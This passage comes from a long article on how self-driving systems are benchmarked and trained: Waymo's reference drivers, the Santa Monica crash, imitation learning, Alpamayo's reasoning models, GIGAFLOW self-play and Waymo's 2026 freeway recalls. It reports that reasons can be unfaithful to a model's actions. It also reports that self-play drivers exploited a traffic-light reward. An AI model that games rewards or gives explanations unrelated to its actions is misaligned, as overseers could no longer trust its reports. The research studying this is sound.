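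(The 82.3% may contain a small misprint, since 53 crashes in 64 runs would be 82.8%.)

A faithful copy of a human driver includes the human's limits, some of which are useful. Waiting for more evidence kept the simulated driver from stopping in front of a car that it could have steered around. Expecting others to follow the rules lets a driver pass oncoming traffic without braking for every car. But limiting the number of plans considered only saves thinking, so a computer that can check 10,000 plans in time gains nothing by stopping at 1,000.

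More planning would not have been enough, since the model still crashed in half of the medium runs. The remaining crashes happened because the model was uncertain about where the other car would go and expected it to return to its lane. The version with no uncertainty avoided them all, partly by luck, because the path it assumed for the other car turned out to be right.

### How much the theory contributes

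These experiments support the individual mechanisms better than they support active inference as a whole. Removing epistemic value made no significant difference except to response times in the rear-end scenario. Schumann and colleagues accept that they could drop it for these tests, which would leave a model close to an existing engineering method for planning under uncertainty. They keep it because it matters when a driver can act to see more, such as by moving over to look past a van.

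Fitting the model by hand is another weakness. The fit is most sensitive to the rate at which surprise accumulates and the penalty for a crash, and small changes to either can make it much worse. The penalty for leaving the road tripled from 5,000 in the earlier version, but changes to it made no significant difference.

The other car in these simulations never reacts to the ego vehicle, so the model cannot represent two drivers negotiating. Its looming formula applies only to objects straight ahead. Schumann and colleagues say the model would need other perceptual thresholds for somebody who steps into the road from the side, and further work to handle several road users hidden behind obstacles. Modelling the child behind the ball would require both changes.

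Waymo has a stake in the result. It employed four of the seven authors, paid TU Delft for part of Schumann's research, and uses the model to judge its own cars. The techniques may also appear in two patent applications. The researchers have released their code for non-commercial use, so others can check the simulations.

### The earlier benchmark, NIEON

Before ReD, Waymo used a simpler reference driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The Robot Report explains that NIEON measures response time from the moment something in the surroundings begins to surprise the driver, and that this time depends on how the situation develops. This is more realistic than the fixed reaction times in some regulatory models, because people respond faster when danger grows faster. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, whereas ReD can also change its plan partway through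 an evasive manoeuvre.

NIEON represents a driver who never looks away from the road. Because all real drivers sometimes do, Waymo (2022) describes NIEON as a level of performance that no human population reaches. The company uses it to evaluate new software releases.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo's researchers (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's system with NIEON. They reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of human driving in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's system in the place of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. In 16 cases, the system still needed to take urgent evasive action. They then simulated NIEON in the same cases.

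| Result | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every case. That is encouraging, although the difference in crashes prevented is only two.

The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict, for example by slowing down where parked cars block the view, from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. NIEON does only the second. In each simulation it takes over at the speed Waymo's system had chosen, so if that speed was too high, both drivers start too fast and the comparison does not reveal it.

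### The child in Santa Monica

This limitation became important on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also wrote that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and it called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

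The statement did not name the model. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, associates the claim with NIEON. He objects that such a model measures the response to a child who is already visible and leaves out how cautious the car should have been before that. In his view, a child appearing between stopped cars during school drop-off is an ordinary event that a careful driver would have been prepared for.

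The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating the same issue and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, reports in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), that the car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The girl had minor injuries. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

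If the car and the human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, a rough calculation suggests that the human hits the child at 14 mph instead of 6 mph because the human starts braking about a quarter of a second later. The car's earlier braking is a real advantage, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Driving slightly slower beforehand would have mattered even more. Over the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, equally hard braking would have stopped it from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. If the attentive human driver needed one second to react, they could have stopped in time from about 14 mph. These estimates assume that the child appeared at the same distance, but they support Koopman's point that caution could have prevented a crash that quick reactions only made milder.

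They do not establish that a careful human would have been driving that slowly. Waymo's car was already travelling 8 mph below the limit, and many people might have passed the line of stopped cars faster. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video, including what the child was doing before emerging.

### Who decides what "careful and competent" means

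NIEON tests some of the competence but none of the care that Wang and colleagues want in a reference driver. Waymo says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. That may be possible, since an earlier active inference model from the same line of research dealt with blocked views. But ReD's three main tests all concern what a driver does after somebody else has created a conflict.

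ReD also raises a problem that NIEON mostly avoids. ReD's designers fitted it to how ordinary people behaved, and most of those people crashed in the medium oncoming-car condition, so even an accurate model of them may fall short of the "careful and competent" standard that drivers are supposed to meet. A machine that crashed in 80% of the medium runs would do slightly better than ReD. Giving the reference driver ten times as many plans would raise the standard, but the model would then no longer match the people whose behaviour made it credible. Someone has to choose how many plans a competent driver ought to consider, because experiments can't determine that number.

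Much of the choice currently lies with the companies that build the models. Waymo says it is working with regulators and SAE, a standards organisation, to agree on how to use reference drivers. Regulators have also written reference models into rules, as the United Nations did for automated lane keeping.

Others want to change what the benchmark measures. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions, and propose a framework for judging all of a car's behaviour. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing benchmark models for relying on rules and handling only one to three road users, and proposes learning a model of a reference driver from a large collection of human driving.

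Such a collection of recordings could show how fast people usually drive past a school at drop-off time, but not by itself how fast they should, because it would include drivers in a hurry. To judge the Santa Monica crash, a reference driver would need to set its own speed before the child came into view, and regulators would have to decide whose speed counts as careful.

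## Learning from human drivers or without them

Machines can also learn from recordings of human driving, and three training methods differ in how much they rely on people. Imitation learning copies recorded actions. Vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce both words and driving actions, can also learn to state a reason before they act. In self-play, copies of one system practise driving with one another in simulation, without human recordings. If self-play works as well as the other two methods, a machine can learn to drive without copying people.

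### How small mistakes grow

An imitation learner has practised only in the positions where human drivers put the car. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as the situation resembles its training data. Over *T* steps of an open-loop test, which never leaves the human's path, it makes about ε*T* mistakes. When the system drives for itself, a mistake at step *t* can take the car somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case, it then makes a mistake at every remaining step, and the expected total is about

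Σ ε(*T* − *t*) ≈ ε*T*²/2

A one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has 600 steps. With one mistake per 10,000 decisions, the open-loop test would average 0.06 mistakes and the worst closed-loop case 18. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

Real systems do better than this, because a car that drifts ten centimetres can usually steer back. But careful drivers seldom drift far, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. One remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner drive, has an expert say what to do in the situations it gets into, and adds the answers to the training data. Another is to train in a simulator that responds to the car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) introduces software for this and says that it exposes compounding errors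 that fixed datasets miss.

More recordings help too, since a larger collection contains more recoveries and more unusual junctions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes 80,000 hours of driving recorded in more than 1,700 cities. Even so, one of the project's models, which output only a path, left the road in 17% of 75 simulated 20-second scenarios. NVIDIA had chosen difficult scenarios, so this is not the rate for ordinary driving.

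In an open-loop test, making such a model six times larger did not reduce its error, which went from 0.971 to 0.976 metres. The problem may be what the recordings contain. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that imitation learns from a fixed and narrow range of behaviour, in which many dangerous encounters are extremely rare. If a ball rolled out in front of a car once in 10,000 hours, NVIDIA's collection would contain eight examples. More data of the same kind does not fix causal confusion either, because the brake light also comes on in the new recordings.

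### From image to reason to path

Language might fill some of these gaps. A model that has read a great deal of text may connect balls with children even if its driving recordings hardly ever do. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models try to use such knowledge in four steps:

1. An encoder converts recent camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens.
2. A language model reads the tokens and writes a reason, such as "Slow down to give way to the cyclist beside the turning van".
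3. A second network starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in ten rounds, using the images, the motion and the reason.
4. The system converts the result, 64 pairs of values at intervals of a tenth of a second, into a path covering the next 6.4 seconds.

The first version took 99 milliseconds for the whole sequence, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

To teach the model to write reasons, NVIDIA prepared 700,000 labelled video clips. People labelled some and other AI models labelled many. Each label names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of 15, along with what caused them. Those causes must be visible before the decision, because a labeller who watches the whole clip could otherwise attribute the braking to a child who had not yet appeared.

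*DriveLM* (2023) divides the reasoning into a graph of questions and answers, whose connections show which earlier answers each question depends on. The questions run from perception through prediction to planning. At the junction with the van, they might be what is beside the van (a cyclist), what the van will do (turn right) and what the ego vehicle should do (slow down). Unlike a scene graph, which contains objects, this graph can also include questions about something no camera has detected, such as a child who might follow a ball.

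AIBA also offered explanations in words, but only after choosing a manoeuvre. In Alpamayo the words come first, so they could influence the driving.

### What the reasons add

To test this, NVIDIA trained two models on the same clips, one with written reasons and one without, and had each drive the 75 difficult scenarios.

| Measure | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17.0 ± 3.0% | 11.0 ± 2.0% |
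| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4.0 ± 3.0% | 3.0 ± 2.0% |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, without rear-end encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The car stayed on the road in four or five more scenarios out of 75. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but that is less than one scenario, and the error ranges overlap. The last row hardly changes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test involved no negotiation between vehicles.

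NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters. On a different set of 913 simulated scenes, it scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a version of Alpamayo 1.5. The new model is more than three times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

A model that gives better reasons does not necessarily drive better. After the first model learned from the labelled clips, NVIDIA trained it further with different rewards. Another AI model graded its reasons from 0 to 5, and a simple program checked whether its path matched its stated decision.

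| Rewards in further training | Path error | Grade for reasons | Path matches reason | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good reasons, matching path | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, matching path, safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded its model only for producing good reasons, the reasons sounded better but matched the model's path less often. Rewarding the match directly improved it, though the figure of 0.85 comes from the same kind of check used in training. The largest drop in close encounters came from rewarding safety, which doesn't require the model to produce any reasons.

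### Does the stated reason drive the car?

A driving model can write a sensible reason for its path but choose the path on other grounds. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without different kinds of information. A model given text about the driving situation but no images planned about as well as one that had both and wrote out its reasoning. The models relied heavily on the text.

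*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Four finished models wrote their reasons, then planned again from the same images after the researchers edited the text. One edit deleted the reason, and another changed the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. The researchers subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and, for scale, measured the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives the average change in the planned path, in metres.

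| Model | Reason deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

(AutoVLA's figures come from the recordings used for the Alpamayo models, and ORION's from DriveLM's.)

ORION planned much the same path whatever decision the text gave. AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to a changed decision. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning, so a false reason could mislead it, but its path hardly changed when it had no reason.

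Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the largest effect of a changed decision was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since nudging right instead of left should change a path less than losing all camera input. For Alpamayo-1.5, the changed decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. It is also unclear how strongly a car should respond to the text. If the text puts a truck on the wrong side and the cameras show where it is, a safe car should rely on the cameras.

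They also checked whether unedited reasons that mentioned left or right matched the side on which the planned path ended. AutoVLA's path agreed with its reason in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. Alpamayo-R1's agreed in 59 of 121 and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, both no better than chance.

This test may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose reasons include small nudges within a lane. In 6.4 seconds at 50 km/h, a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre moves a car about 4 metres sideways relative to its starting direction, far more than a nudge does. AutoVLA scored high, but it receives driving instructions, which could determine both its words and its path. That would explain why its reasons matched its actions so well even though changing the reasons had so little effect.

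In a third test, the researchers took an object that a model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the camera images. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the text did depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new reason.

Training a driving model to write reasons can improve its driving even if the reasons don't control what it does. The network may learn to detect relevant things in the scene and use them whatever the text says. Schmidt and colleagues found something similar when they trained models with scene graphs, which improved driving even though the models no longer received them on the road. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a faster model may keep the gains from training on reasons without keeping the reasons faithful. An engineer investigating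 a crash could then read a plausible explanation that had little to do with its cause. *VLADriveBench* (2026) extends the question of faithfulness to closed-loop driving, where an early mismatch between words and actions can affect everything that follows.

### How well the models understand traffic

*A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding* (Sohn, Reis and colleagues, 2025) divides understanding into what is present, where it is, how it changes over time, and which physical laws and traffic rules apply. A driver combines all four to anticipate what comes next. Sohn and colleagues propose this division as a basis for tests and note that most existing datasets concentrate on what is present.

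*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify the objects that matter, which is close to the question of significance. If a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crossing and a parked car on the right, the light is "active" because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is "dormant" because one step into the road would change what the car should do. The parked car is a "distractor". The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such scenes, including what would happen if the light were red.

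The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. The three general-purpose models scored 18 percentage points higher on average than the ten built for driving. Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model that Chembu and colleagues paired with Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 36.9%. Some of the gap may be because the driving models lost skill at answering questions, since the benchmark marked unreadable answers wrong.

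Training a model to drive can evidently damage the general knowledge that made language attractive. Results on NVIDIA's own benchmark of driving reasons also suggest this, with Alpamayo 2 Super scoring 0.433 and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scoring 0.502.

Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions and how accurately it planned paths. With so few models, the data are also compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions.

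Good general knowledge is not enough to steer a car either. *DrivingBench* (2026) had leading general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla round a course marked with cones and give a short reason with every command. Eight of the 11 attempts failed at the first turn.

### Is driving like language?

People may understand traffic in much the way they understand language, even when they are not talking to themselves. In *Understanding common human driving semantics for autonomous vehicles*, Xia, Geng and colleagues (2023) compared driving with language in two experiments using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They report that driving activated the auditory cortex, which processes sound, in a hierarchical way. They liken this to how people build meaning from words, and designed a model that interprets other drivers' behaviour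 over long stretches in a similar hierarchy.

The comparison is suggestive, but EEG locates activity only roughly, and one region can serve several purposes. Even a shared hierarchy would not mean that drivers think in sentences. If anything, the finding supports grouping small movements into larger units, such as the Xi'an group's "is changing lanes", more than it supports writing out a reason before every manoeuvre.

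### Sixteen hundred million kilometres without a human

Self-play uses neither recorded actions nor written reasons. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each, and one neural network controls every road user. Each road user earns reward for reaching its own destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and moving jerkily.

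The simulator varies the weights of these rewards, so some road users drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. None can see another's reward weights or destination. The network therefore has to cope with drivers whose behaviour it cannot predict from its own, which guards against the danger of practising only with drivers that behave as it does.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The run includes about a thousand times as many hours of driving as NVIDIA's collection. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, it costs under $8,000. The network has only six million parameters, although it does not have to interpret images.

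Without further training, the network beat the previous best systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. Engineers had designed or trained each of those systems specifically for one benchmark. The network had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that only five, all in Waymax, were both avoidable and the network's fault. In many of the others, the network's car already overlapped another road user at the start, typically a pedestrian in Waymax, or a simulated car swerved into it.

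The network also learned what to pay attention to without any record of human gaze. When the researchers removed other road users one at a time, its choices changed most when the missing road user had affected its route or safety. It could ignore a car parked a few metres away and respond to an obstruction 150 metres down the road.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that competent driving requires copying people. Imitation and reasoning models might have acquired their skill from human examples or from something else in their training, but GIGAFLOW learned without any record of how people drive or any theory of how they think. People still contributed a good deal to its training by choosing the rewards, drawing the lanes and writing the traffic rules into the penalties.

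The self-play system also learned differently from people. After about 3 million kilometres, more than most people drive in a lifetime, its cars still could not reliably merge from the far lane when an accident blocked the road. After 90 million kilometres, they always succeeded. A person who understands why the other cars are merging needs far less practice. Self-play makes up for the lack of such understanding with far more driving, which is practical only in simulation.

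### What the simulation left out

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. Their network receives the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise, instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* begins to address the missing perception by using a form of DAgger to train simulated drivers on camera-like views.

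The average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents is the figure most likely to mislead. It comes from a simulation in which the same network controlled all the traffic and every driver was set to put safety first. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with drunk, distracted and impatient people.

Even the benchmarks based on real recordings contain few human reactions. In nuPlan and Waymax, other cars respond to the ego vehicle using a formula for following the car in front, and in Waymax they follow paths recorded from human drivers. These results therefore show that the network can drive on real road layouts among plausible traffic, but not that it can negotiate with a person.

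A fifth of its infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted from the pavement into the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute these to the benchmark, because the simulated people never react to the car and avoiding them would require tailoring the system to this one situation. Koopman's objection after the Santa Monica crash applies here too. A careful driver slows down where a child might run out, but a system rewarded for arriving quickly learns that caution only if enough simulated children run out during training.

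GIGAFLOW's pedestrians are also poor models of people. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians all share the same basic rules of motion and receive destinations in the same way. SHRED gives each type its own rules and its own way of receiving destinations. None of GIGAFLOW's road users has a face or hands, so the network's training included no nods, waves or raised palms.

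Customs are a deeper problem, because rewards may not determine them. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap on a hill. "The car going uphill goes first" and "the car going downhill goes first" work equally well, as long as both drivers follow the same rule. Cars trained only with each other could settle on either and never crash. If one of them then met a human driver who followed the other custom, both would go or both would wait, and more practice in the same simulation would not correct the mismatch.

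*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on GIGAFLOW's ideas to train drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them in real traffic. The drivers negotiated junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they fell short of GIGAFLOW's scores, disregarded stop signs and found ways to exploit the reward at traffic lights. They also relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, as might be expected of drivers trained alongside copies of themselves.

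### Do people want human-like driving?

Xia and colleagues call driving like humans "the ultimate goal" of autonomous driving, but passengers may not want a car that drives as they do. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested this in 2017 in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They preferred the style they thought was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. A car that faithfully imitated its owner might therefore disappoint the owner, even if the owner had asked for it. The preferred style also depended on the situation, so no single setting would suit every part of a journey.

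Unlike the passenger, a driver following a self-driving car needs to anticipate when it will brake. Francesca Favarò and colleagues analysed the accident reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California filed between September 2014 and March 2017, and found that rear-end collisions were the most common type. The cars may have braked where people did not expect it, but this is weak evidence, because human drivers also often run into each other from behind, and a car waiting at a red light can be hit however normally it drives.

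*SPACeR* (2025) similarly argues that a self-play system that only maximises its rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. But a car can be predictable without copying everything that people do. A car that always leaves a long gap is unusual, but the driver behind can soon learn what to expect. Long waits at stop signs are more confusing because they look like a signal for others to go first.

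Several researchers therefore add some human driving to self-play. SPACeR uses a model trained on human driving to reward behaviour that people would find plausible, and its reported results are competitive with those of the best imitation learners. An earlier method used a few human demonstrations to keep self-play close to human habits. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also argues for this combination. The system learns most of its driving skill through self-play and uses recordings of human drivers to learn conventions that self-play cannot teach, such as which car goes first at the narrow gap.

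## Situations the rules do not cover: police blockades, closed lanes and hand signals

Drivers meet at narrow gaps often enough that a machine can learn from recordings who goes first. In rarer situations, a driver has to work out what is happening from whatever is in view. Thousands of robotaxis now encounter such situations on public roads. In November 2026, a Waymo car in California came up behind police officers who had closed a freeway with their cars, and it moved to pass them.

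### The blockade on Interstate 280

Californians call this kind of police manoeuvre a traffic break. As Hogan describes it in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars usually join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The traffic behind them slows, and a stretch of empty road opens ahead, where crews can clear debris or a crash.

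Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reconstructs the incident from video and a statement by the California Highway Patrol:

1. On Friday 6 November, officers held back northbound traffic on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, to clear debris.
2. A driverless Waymo reached the line of stopped cars and edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, then paused.
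3. Several officers used their cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap.
4. The Waymo dropped back into the line.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. Rivers places the incident a day after three Waymos entered a construction zone, which would make it about 10 November.

### A ban, a pause and two recalls

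The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban six days later. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited the blockade and an incident in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The DMV said the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of their "recurring incursions" into construction zones. It seems to have been more worried about the closed lanes than about the blockade, which drew millions of views online.

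Waymo then stopped all freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November the company filed two recalls with NHTSA. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually new software. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

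The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall report, according to which Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

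The second recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

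### What the empty road means

Hogan was confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Hogan used common sense to infer that an officer swerving about with the lights on "probably isn't looking for a race".

Together, the cues suggest that the police are holding traffic back, probably for a reason that drivers cannot see yet. Weaving slowly across every lane stops anyone from overtaking, which explains the empty road ahead, and it would not help an officer in a hurry. No single cue is enough to show this, because a weaving car may have a drunk driver, flashing lights often mean that a police car wants to get past, and an empty road normally means that it is safe to speed up.

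A scene graph would need links like these to support the same conclusion:

| From | Link | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol car | is holding back | All traffic behind it | Lights, slow weaving across every lane |
| Patrol car | is keeping clear | Road ahead | Queue behind, no traffic in front |
| Unseen hazard | is the reason for | Blockade | Knowledge of why police stop traffic |
| Ego vehicle | must stay behind | Patrol car | Police authority over drivers |

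The Irvine laboratory's rules for distance, direction and lanes would produce none of these links. They would place the patrol car in one lane, then the next, without connecting it to the lanes it had just left. As with the child behind the ball, the most important object, the hazard, is out of view. Gibson and Crooks's field of safe travel also depends on knowledge here. A driver who didn't understand the blockade would see the gap beside the patrol car as the way into a long, safe stretch of road.

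A rule against overtaking a patrol car with its lights on might have been enough on Interstate 280. But it could also leave a robotaxi stuck behind a patrol car parked at a crash, where officers often want traffic to keep moving past. Designers would have to write exceptions, and each would depend on what the officer was trying to do.

Hand signals also require the software to store past orders. An officer's order to stop still applies when a bus passes between the officer and the car, but it may lapse if the officer walks away. Suchan and colleagues' system can keep track of a cyclist who disappears behind a car. With an officer, the software must also store the order and determine whether it still applies. If it kept the last order for a fixed number of seconds, it would drop some orders while the officer was still hidden and sometimes keep the car waiting after the officer had left.

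### Earlier mistakes

Waymo had already recalled its software in the summer over problems in construction zones. The company describes 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

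One passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a ride in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. The car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and somebody shouted "Stop Waymo".

Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them a higher priority and slow down in them. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". That improvement probably would not have helped on Interstate 280, where police were clearing debris from an ordinary stretch of freeway.

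Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. On 30 July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company's cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days. The next series of closed-lane incidents began in October. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (Koopman) had already criticised the company for relying on quick fixes that did not work.

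The school-bus recall of December 2025 shows in more detail how a mistake can arise. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars did stop, but some drove on before the lights went off. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path.

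Earlier versions had the same feature without this problem, so a change to prediction had made an existing courtesy dangerous. The software represented a relation that a considerate driver would also notice, "is in the way of", but gave it more weight than the duty to wait. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated the cars in November 2025. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has since opened a new inquiry, because Waymos continued to pass stopped school buses and most of the violations came after the update.

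Another recall, filed in May 2026, concerned floods. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Fewer crashes, strange mistakes

Despite these failures, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This comparison uses real crashes, unlike the company's simulations with its reference driver. The basic method is to divide the number of crashes of a given severity by the distance driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers, which is often calculated from police records.

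Suppose people would have had 100 serious crashes over the distance the robotaxis covered, and the robotaxis had five, a 95% reduction. A count that small is strongly affected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 1.6 to 11.7 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 88% to 98%, which would still be a large advantage.

The choice of human benchmark can introduce larger errors. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a robotaxi rate that includes freeway driving will look too good next to a human rate for city streets alone. Many minor crashes also go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless researchers correct for it. This matters less for serious crashes. An average human rate also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a machine can beat that rate without driving better than the alert expert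 whom Plebe and colleagues want to copy.

Waymo says its cars reduce crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". That is plausible, because a computer doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once. It also helps explain how a system can crash less than people while misreading scenes that most of them understand. In ordinary traffic, the system can avoid most collisions if it tracks where things are and where they are going, even if it can't determine why they are moving that way. A closed lane can even look safer than an open one because it has fewer cars.

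Rare situations also have little effect on crash rates. If misread scenes had caused five more serious crashes in the example above, the robotaxis would have had ten, still 90% fewer than human drivers. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions, so they did not add to the crash rate.

Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that driving into closed lanes is safe. Even if each incident had an independent 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% probability of seeing none in eleven incidents. Other people may also have prevented crashes. The officers on Interstate 280 physically stopped the Waymo from reaching the road they were trying to clear. A highway worker who expects a lane to be empty may not have time to stop a car that enters it.

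### What went wrong inside the software

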